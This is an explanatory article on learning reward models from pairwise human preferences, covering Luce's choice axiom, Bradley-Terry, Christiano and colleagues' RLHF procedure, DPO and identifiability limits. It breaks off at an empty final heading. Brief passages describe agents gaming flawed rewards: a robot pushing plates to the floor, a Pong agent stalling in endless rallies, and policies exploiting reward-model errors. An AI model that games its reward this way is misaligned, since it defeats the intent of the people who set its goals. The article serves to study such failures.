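# Learning reward from pairwise human preferences with Luce-Shepard choice models, and the assumptions that limit it

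## What a choice between two behaviours is taken to say about reward

Reward learning from human preferences is a way of giving an AI system a goal without writing the goal down. People compare two things the system has done, such as two short videos of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. An algorithm then looks for a rule that explains these picks by assigning a number to each behaviour, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour with high numbers. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard part of how companies train chatbots. It needs a theory of how people choose in order to turn picks into numbers. Nearly all work on it uses one family of theories, which psychologists and statisticians developed between the 1920s and the 1950s for jobs like grading handwriting and ranking tournament players.

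### Reward functions, and why people compare

A reward function gives each behaviour, or each step of it, a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, shifting it towards behaviour that earns more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. Elsewhere somebody has to write the reward function, which is often very hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in camera pixels and joint angles. A simpler function that roughly captures the aim tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. For instance, a robot rewarded for an empty table gets the same reward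 if it pushes the plates onto the floor.

If a person can demonstrate a task, an algorithm can try to infer the reward function from the demonstrations. But people can recognise success at many tasks they can't perform, such as steering a robot that has dozens of joints and a body unlike a human's. People could also score the system's behaviour throughout training, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues call human feedback on that scale prohibitively expensive. Their solution, now the usual one, is to collect a modest number of human judgments and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a learned approximation of the reward function, usually a neural network, and it supplies the reward for the rest of training.

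Raters are the people, or sometimes AI systems, who judge the behaviours. A rater who scores videos out of ten has to keep the same scale in mind from the first video to the hundredth, whereas choosing the better of two needs no scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and equally useful for learning what they prefer. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and it leaves out how much better the winner was. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for asking people directly how large the difference is. Most work still uses pairwise comparisons, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to their simplicity and natural fit with probabilistic models of choice.

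A comparison is a pair of behaviours together with the rater's choice between them. In robotics and games, the pair is usually two segments, short stretches of behaviour that the rater watches as clips of a second or two. For a chatbot, it is usually two complete answers to the same prompt.

### From Luce's axiom to the Bradley-Terry model

Raters are not perfectly consistent, and one who sees the same closely matched pair on two different days may change her answer. The theory therefore models the probability of each answer, meaning how often a rater would give it if she faced the same choice many times. The model is easiest to define for any number of options and then restrict to two. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, likewise treat a comparison as the simplest case of choosing from a set. In a demonstration, the set contains every performance the person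 could have given, while in a comparison it contains only the two clips on the screen.

The starting point is a constraint that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Let C be everything on offer and let S be some smaller set of options inside it. Luce's choice axiom is that, for any option a in S,

P(a from C) = P(a from S) × P(anything in S from C).

In words, picking a from the full menu is exactly as likely as landing somewhere in S and then picking a from S alone. Now write the same equation for another option b in S, and divide one equation by the other. The last factor cancels:

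P(a from C) / P(b from C) = P(a from S) / P(b from S).

The odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and most of what follows depends on it.

To get a formula, take C to be the set of all the options and let v(a) stand for P(a from C). Rearranging the axiom gives, for any smaller set S,

P(a from S) = v(a) / Σ v(x), where the sum runs over the options x in S.

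Under Luce's choice axiom, every option has a fixed positive value, and the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of the options available. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, states this result for choices in which no probability is exactly zero or one, and adds that the choice probabilities determine the values up to multiplication by a constant. Doubling every value, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

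Suppose a has value 3 and b has value 1. The rater then picks a over b with probability 3/4. If we add an option c with value 4, the values sum to 8, so the rater picks a with probability 3/8, b with probability 1/8 and c with probability 1/2. The probabilities of a and b have both halved, but the odds between them are still 3 to 1. A new option always reduces the probabilities of the existing options by the same proportion, and critics of the axiom have attacked this consequence most.

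The values v have to be positive, while rewards can be any number, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is v = exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is a number that is zero or larger. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out, this is a further assumption on top of Luce's axiom. It produces the Luce-Shepard rule:

P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(x)).

Many papers call this model Boltzmann-rational choice because its formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The factor β is called the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the rater chooses at random, and as β increases, she picks the option with the highest reward more reliably.

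The exponential turns ratios into differences. The odds v(a)/v(b) become exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), which depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. For single choices, the exponential adds no restriction. Any positive value is the exponential of some number, so we can define reward as the logarithm of v. The assumption matters once rewards are added up. Christiano and colleagues sum the predicted reward over the steps of a segment, and the system in training then maximises a similar sum. Summing the values v would give a different ranking of behaviours from summing their logarithms, and Luce's axiom doesn't determine which to use.

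With only two options the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one and equals one half when the reward gap is zero. Equivalently, under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a choice are β times the reward gap, where log-odds means the logarithm of the ratio of the choice's probability to that of the opposite choice. Only the product of β and the gap appears in the formula, so most implementations set β to 1 and include its effect in the scale of the rewards. The log-odds then equal the reward gap, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a gap of ln 3, about 1.1.

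Christiano and colleagues compare the resulting scale to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The two scales differ only in their units, with a reward difference of one equal to about 174 Elo points.

| Reward gap (β = 1) | Odds for the better option | How often the rater picks it | Same gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
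| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 521 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 869 |

Adding ten to every behaviour's reward would leave the differences between rewards unchanged, so no number of comparisons could detect the change. The change is harmless because the best behaviour stays the best. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to such harmless changes.

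The table also shows that this model uses how often raters prefer a as a measure of how much better a is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* objects to this step. Suppose 19 raters in 20 prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 19 in 20 prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose. Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same reward difference, ln 19, or about 2.9 units. The paper also makes the more practical objection that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, so nobody observes the frequency. The reward model has to estimate it by pooling evidence across similar pairs.

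Pairs constrain one another because odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer a to b at 3 to 1, and b to c at 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer a to c at 6 to 1. This matters for what comparison data can check, because Luce's axiom is about menus of different sizes, and a dataset made up entirely of pairs has only one size. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note that the classical test for two-option choices is a rule about products of probabilities, equivalent to this multiplying of odds, and that the axiom characterises the model only when every possible choice set is available. Actual datasets usually fit neither case, and they work out the conditions for the general one.

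### Two other routes to the same formula

Luce's axiom constrains the choices but doesn't describe what happens inside the rater. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already offered such a description in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he proposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that people pick whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In present terms, the rater sees βr plus random noise for each option and picks the option with the largest total. Economists call this a random-utility model. Thurstone's noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the noise instead follows the Gumbel distribution (Yellott's "double exponential"), a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side, the result is exactly Luce's formula. This is because Gumbel noise is minus the logarithm of a random waiting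 time, so picking the largest noisy reward is equivalent to picking the first of several alarm clocks to ring. Each option has one clock, and the clock for option a rings at an average rate of v(a). The chance that it rings first is v(a) divided by the sum of all the rates.

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from almost no psychological assumptions. A perfectly rational person would always pick the option with the highest reward. Suppose a real person falls short of that reward by an average of ε, and we know nothing else about her. Many patterns of choice have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to adopt the most spread-out one, since any other would assume information we don't have. This gives log P = βr plus a constant, which is the Luce-Shepard rule. The shortfall ε fixes β, and a bigger shortfall means a smaller β. For example, if two options are one unit of reward apart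 and someone picks the worse one a quarter of the time, ε is 0.25 and β is about 1.1.

The maximum-entropy argument concerns what a modeller should assume when ignorant. It uses no observations of people, so it is not evidence that raters behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a related justification, in which finding the best option takes a person effort, and that effort is treated like energy in physics. The paper also argues that inferring what people value requires richer models of imperfect rationality, and notes that random-utility models offer other plausible forms of noisy choice.

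The shape of the noise hardly matters for ordinary pairs. In the chain above, where raters pick a over b 75% of the time and b over c two thirds of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they pick a over c 85.7% of the time. Thurstone's simplest model, which assumes normal noise, predicts 86.5%. It would take a great many comparisons to tell those apart. The models differ more when the gap in reward is large. At five times the gap that produces a 75% choice, the rater gets it wrong about once in 244 tries under Bradley-Terry and about once in 2,700 under Thurstone's model. A single surprising answer on an easy pair therefore counts for much more under Thurstone's model.

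### Who proposed what

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He chose the normal curve tentatively and wrote that other shapes might be worth trying. Case V, his simplest version, assumes that impressions of every object fluctuate by the same amount, and he recommended it only for rather coarse scaling. His law applied primarily to one observer judging the same pairs repeatedly. He thought it safe to extend it to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. RLHF routinely pools raters, usually without checking for such splits.

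Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same formula in the 1920s for working out tournament results. Roger Shepard's connection to the Luce-Shepard rule is looser than the name suggests, because his 1957 paper *Stimulus and response generalization* modelled how people confuse similar stimuli, not which ones they prefer. In his model, the chance of confusion decays exponentially as the psychological distance between the stimuli grows.

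Luce published his choice axiom in 1959. According to an account of his work in Decision Science News, he meant it to be simple enough that a failed prediction would show which part needed repair, and did not put it forward as the correct theory of choice. He also printed a table showing that its predictions for pairs are virtually identical to those of Thurstone's theory. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed in the 1960s that Thurstone's model with Gumbel noise reproduces the axiom for menus of any size. Yellott then proved that for menus of three, Gumbel noise is the only kind that does so, provided the noise is independent and has the same shape for every option. For pairs alone, other distributions also work.

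Yellott also showed that, among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees that the probability of choosing each kind of option stays the same when every option is duplicated the same number of times. This condition seems reasonable. For example, someone should be equally likely to choose coffee whether she is offered one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, or ten identical servings of each.

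Economists took up the same mathematics to forecast demand. Daniel McFadden, for example, used it to predict how many people would ride the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built (Koyejo, *Human Preference Models*). By the time Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to clips of simulated robots, the formula had been used for decades, nearly always on a limited number of distinct options. As of 2026, fitting a reward model under a random-utility model is still the standard procedure, and Bradley-Terry is the widely used version, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

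### What the model assumes about a rater

Lists of the model's assumptions differ a little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives four: preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), a single number per option determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and they don't depend on the individual rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) combines most of these into one assumption, that some reward function gives the right choice probability for every prompt and pair of answers. Transitivity follows from having one number per option, so it doesn't need to be listed separately.

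Two further assumptions are easy to miss. The whole derivation depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this assumption is not apparent when all the data are pairs. The formula also assumes that raters have no consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers. It has no term for such a bias, so the bias becomes part of the fitted reward. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters makes it true of the data, but a consistent bias need not cause this. The model can fit the choices perfectly well and still return the wrong reward.

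Put together, the assumptions are these:

1. Each option has one score for the rater, and the score stays the same from one occasion to the next and from one pairing to another.
2. The chance of an error depends only on the reward gap, so two pairs with the same gap are equally easy to judge.
3. The odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
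4. Raters are interchangeable, with the same scores and the same β, so it makes no difference who answered which question.
5. Raters have no systematic bias, meaning error that leans in a consistent direction and so does not average out with more data.

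## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward to them

Training a reward model requires comparisons and a rule for turning each one into a small correction to the model. Christiano and colleagues published a procedure in 2017 that provides both, and chatbot training still follows its outline. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, which have programmed reward functions. They hid these functions from the agent (the system in training) and used them afterwards to measure its performance.

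### The training loop

Two neural networks learn side by side. The policy decides what the agent does at each step, and the reward model gives each step a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program takes pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater.
3. The reward model trains on the raters' answers and supplies the rewards that the policy learns from.

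The agent started by moving at random, and a quarter of the robotics comparisons came from this stage. The program then collected comparisons less and less often, but continued throughout training because an improving agent gets into situations the reward model was not trained on.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks and 1.7 seconds in Atari. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The two clips in a pair usually began from different situations. The researchers told raters to choose the one "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer.

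Raters could also press "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded every "can't tell" and recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip. Half votes are only a convention, since Bradley-Terry divides all the probability between the two options and never predicts a tie. *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to correct a learned simulator of the agent's environment, still records ties this way.

The researchers also had to keep the tasks from revealing the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed early endings from the robotics tasks, because if an episode stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters.

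### One update, with numbers

Call the two segments a and b, and let R(a) and R(b) be the predicted rewards summed over their steps. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted probability p that the rater picks a is the logistic function of the gap R(a) − R(b). After the rater answers, the loss is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if she picked a, 0 if she picked b, and ½ for a tie. This is the cross-entropy loss. For a clear choice, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her actual answer. Minimising the total over all comparisons therefore selects the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

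The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is p − y, the prediction minus the answer. Training moves the gap in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to this error. If the summed rewards are 2 for a and 1 for the alternative, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater picks a is 73%.

| Rater's answer | Loss | Push on the reward gap | Loss if 10% of answers are random |
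|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a | 0.31 | +0.27 | 0.35 |
| Tie | 0.81 | −0.23 | 0.79 |
| Picks b | 1.31 | −0.73 | 1.23 |

If we could adjust the two sums directly, with a step size of 0.5, an answer of b would move them from 2 and 1 to about 1.63 and 1.37, and the predicted probability of a would fall from 73% to 57%. An answer of a would move them to about 2.13 and 0.87, and the probability would rise to 78%. The less probable an answer was under the model, the more it changes the sums.

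The sum counts every step equally, so one comparison pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the winning clip by the same amount, including the irrelevant ones. In practice the update changes the network's weights, so it also changes the predicted reward of similar moments in other clips. The error on irrelevant steps can be canceled only by other comparisons in which those steps appear in losing clips, and this is how the model learns which part of a clip mattered.

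The last column of the table shows predictions from a modified model, in which Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. They made this change because people make some mistakes however easy the pair is, whereas under Bradley-Terry the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. The change turns p into 0.9p + 0.05, so the 73% prediction becomes 71%. Predictions then stay between 5% and 95%, and the loss from a contrary answer is at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Without this limit, a contrary answer on a pair with a gap of 10 would produce a loss of 10, and one accidental answer could outweigh dozens of careful ones.

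### Ensembles, choice of queries and normalising

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models and averaged their outputs. Each model trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They tested each model on the roughly 37% of comparisons left out of its training. They also penalised large network weights, and tuned the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

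The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the rater. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each of the three models predict the rater's answer, and sent her the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea was that an answer teaches little if all the models already agree on it. In some of the tasks, however, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no improvement over random choice and went back to it, partly because the ensemble slowed training down.

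Before training the policy on the predicted rewards, the program shifts them to a mean of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation. The shift doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the two clips in a pair have the same length and the prediction depends only on the difference between their total rewards. The right standard deviation depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used 1 for the robot tasks and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also chose 0.05 by trial and error, and reported that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to this value.

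### What the experiments found

The main experiments compared reward from human raters, a synthetic rater, and the true reward function. The synthetic rater is a program that always picks the segment with more true reward.

In the eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the performance of reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. The researchers suggest that the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to success, so the policy can start learning earlier. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic ones, except on a walking robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. The instructions for Ant told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped the robot learn.

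Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a good deal but never reached that level. Human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent that explores at random seldom manages, while the raters rewarded any progress towards it.

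Raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task making comparisons, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

They also trained three behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to rate. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars.

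The human results warrant caution because each comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three or five. The researchers also did the rating themselves for two of the robotics tasks and all the new behaviours, so those raters knew how the algorithm worked.

The synthetic results are also weak evidence for the choice rule. Bradley-Terry predicts frequent errors on close pairs, yet the method worked with a synthetic rater that never errs. Training can therefore produce good behaviour even when the model of the rater is wrong, at least if the rater makes fewer mistakes than the model predicts.

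Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part. In another test, they fitted the model to each segment's true total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better in Atari.

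### From clips to whole answers

For a language model, the segment is a complete answer to a prompt. With a for the answer the rater chose, b for the one she rejected and x for the prompt, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the same loss as before, with one reward for the whole answer in place of a sum over steps. The reward model is usually itself a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The standard recipe reads this number at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and discards the outputs at all the earlier ones, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

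Fitting a reward model can be a small job. *OR Else* (2026) used 8,000 comparisons to train a small network on top of a language model of about a billion parameters, which was left unchanged. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so a loss near that value means the model has learned nothing about which answers people prefer.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard early recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model against the reward model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers usually train the reward model for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. The reinforcement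 learning stage also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those in its training data.

Developers have also tried to use the strength of a rater's preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that a stronger preference required a larger gap to reach the same loss. For example, if one answer scores 5 out of 5 and the other scores 2, the margin could be 3. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank as the models grew.

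### Rankings of several answers

Reading a prompt takes time, so having a rater rank several answers to it can be efficient. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs are closely related, and Lambert explains that shuffling them into the dataset as separate examples makes the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

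The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the rater picks the best answer from the full set by the Luce-Shepard rule, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end. For answers in the order 1, 2, …, K, the probability of the ranking is

P = ∏ₖ [ exp(r(k)) / Σ exp(r(j)) ], where the sum runs over the answers from k to K.

This is the Bradley-Terry model when there are two answers. With more than two, it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives at every stage, since removing the winner must not change the odds among the remaining answers.

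Plackett-Luce assigns a ranking a different probability than a model that treats it as a set of independent pairwise comparisons. If three answers have values (the exponentials of their rewards) of 4, 3 and 1, Plackett-Luce gives a probability of 4/8 × 3/4, or 37.5%, to ranking them in that order. Three independent comparisons give 4/7 × 4/5 × 3/4, about 34%. They also put 17% of the probability on cycles, such as the first answer beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. No ranking can contain a cycle. According to Lambert, the Starling chat models used a Plackett-Luce-style loss, but pairs remain more common.

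### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. The derivation starts from the usual reinforcement learning objective. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer a to prompt x, and π₀(a|x) the probability under the starting model. Reinforcement learning maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

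r(x, a) − λ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)).

The second term is the penalty for drift, and λ sets its strength. (Most papers write β for it, which is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, a) = λ log(π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) + λ log Z(x).

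Substituting this into the objective gives λ log Z(x) minus λ times the average of log(π/π*). That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution π is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can do. But a comparison involves only the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

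P(a over b) = σ( λ log(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − λ log(π*(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) ).

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, with λ log(π/π₀) as its implied reward. DPO still assumes that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The size of the correction is again one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, now multiplied by λ.

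Predicting that a is chosen over b 73% of the time requires a reward gap of 1. If λ is 0.1, the two logarithms must then differ by 10, which means the odds of producing a rather than b must rise by a factor of about 22,000 from the starting model. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, this factor spread over 200 tokens is only about 5% per token.

DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but the two are equivalent only within limits. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the penalty for drift holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model before training reaches it. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers. Lambert describes how training often makes both answers less likely, with the rejected one falling further, and the lost probability may go to answers that are not in the data. Basic DPO also learns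 from a fixed set of comparisons, which is what made the Pong agent go wrong. Later versions generate new answers during training and collect preferences on those.

Several later methods change the choice rule. If a dataset contains each pair only once, every recorded preference looks unanimous, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling however large the reward gap between the two answers grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. SimPO keeps Bradley-Terry but drops the starting model.

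### Use in 2025 and 2026

Bradley-Terry is still the default in published work, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's book and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), but the leading companies don't release their full recipes.

The source of the comparisons has changed more than the loss. In most of the popular public datasets for DPO-style training, a strong language model picks the winner. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. The loss still has the form of a theory of choice, but in this case no rater made choices that it could describe.

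Preference training is also a smaller part of training than in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right, so they don't need to model a rater. They still use comparisons for qualities a program can't check, such as tone and helpfulness.

The main alternative to the Bradley-Terry reward model for those qualities is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the answers before judging them. NVIDIA has used one in its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the choice by citing several studies in which generative models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones and left less room for the policy to exploit their errors. Its 235-billion-parameter judge still learned partly from human comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the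 same kind of judge compared every pair of answers that the model in training produced for a prompt. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had switched to comparing each answer with a fixed one from another company's model, scored on several criteria.

The evidence is mixed on whether generative judges or ordinary reward models judge better, and model size may explain some of the disagreement. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on the standard tests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found ordinary models ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Training also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which concerns creative writing, reinforcement learning raised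 a judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. That accuracy was measured against the labels of a larger AI judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs.

Generative judges can learn from the same comparisons without the Bradley-Terry loss. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then applies it. In training, the judge earns a reward of one if its verdict matches the rater's choice and zero if it doesn't. This avoids the logistic formula but gives the judge no incentive to learn how often raters prefer an answer. If 60% of raters prefer a, the judge scores best by always choosing a, just as it would if 95% did. The Bradley-Terry loss would give those two pairs reward gaps of 0.4 and 2.9.

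## What comparisons can and cannot determine about the reward

If raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and judged every pair of segments as many times as we liked, we would know the exact probability of every choice. Several reward functions could still produce those probabilities, and more comparisons of the same kind would never distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in use, for example the same best behaviour.

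Under the usual model, a reward function can perfectly fit unlimited comparisons between segments of one fixed length and still have different best policies from the true reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show that this happens in some quite ordinary tasks in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step doesn't change the choice probability between two segments of equal length. Two 30-step segments, for example, each gain 30c, so the gap between their rewards stays the same. The best behaviour also stays the same if every episode has the same length. But if the agent's actions can end the episode, the constant can change the best behaviour, because a positive c rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and a negative c penalizes it for doing so.

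Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid on which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A direct route of 5 steps earns −5 and a detour of 20 steps earns −20, so the direct route is better. If the reward for every step increases by 2, the direct route earns 5, the detour earns 20, and the best plan is never to reach the goal. Both reward functions predict the same answers to every comparison between segments of equal length.

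The problem also appeared with human raters. Knox and colleagues collected about 1,800 preferences on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery task on a grid. They scored the policies learned from these preferences on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is moving at random. In the full dataset, the task ended before some segments did, and the standard model learned near-optimal behaviour even from a random tenth of the data. When they removed the pairs containing such segments, the model's policy scored −12.7.

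Segments that run past the end of the task can determine the constant added to each step's reward, because Knox and colleagues fix the reward after the end at zero. Suppose a rater compares a three-step segment that reaches the goal on its first step with one that never reaches it. If each step before the end earns −1, the totals are −1 and −3, and the rater should pick the first segment 88% of the time. If each step earns +1, the totals are 1 and 3, and that share falls to 12%.

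Knox and colleagues call this an imperfect fix because it assumes that raters also value the time after an episode ends at zero. Raters may not do so if, for example, finishing a delivery frees the robot for other useful work. Other researchers have chosen the constant with less justification, for instance by shifting the rewards to a mean of zero. Christiano and colleagues did this, but they also removed early endings to avoid revealing the goal, so the constant no longer affected which policy was best.

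Comparisons between single-step segments also cannot determine the discount factor, because they never involve a later reward. Many tasks multiply reward by this factor, a number below one, once for each step of delay. An agent that can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later should wait if the factor is 0.9 (3 × 0.81 = 2.43) and take the point now if it is 0.5 (3 × 0.25 = 0.75). Single-step comparisons fit both factors equally well, so the developer has to supply the factor.

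### A free constant for every prompt

Chatbot raters compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt therefore changes no choice probability, even if the constant differs between prompts. These shifts do not change the best policy in reinforcement learning, because the best policy for a prompt depends only on the differences in reward between its answers. They also do not change which of several answers to a prompt has the highest reward.

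But developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers from a collection that spans many prompts. The constants then affect which prompts the answers come from. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this effect on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six public reward models, the 30% of answers that the model scored highest had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

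They then changed only the per-prompt constants. From each answer's score they subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, so the original constants carried useful information. This is a little surprising for the three models trained on pairs, because their loss does not determine the constants. The information presumably came from how a network generalises across prompts, which a developer can't count on.

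Ratings can supply information that comparisons leave out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on groups of rated answers, with and without a term in the loss that pushes the average score for each prompt towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term improved the selected answers by 0.12 points. The model without the term ranked slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), so someone choosing between the two by the usual accuracy test would have picked the model that selected worse answers.

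### Scale against rationality

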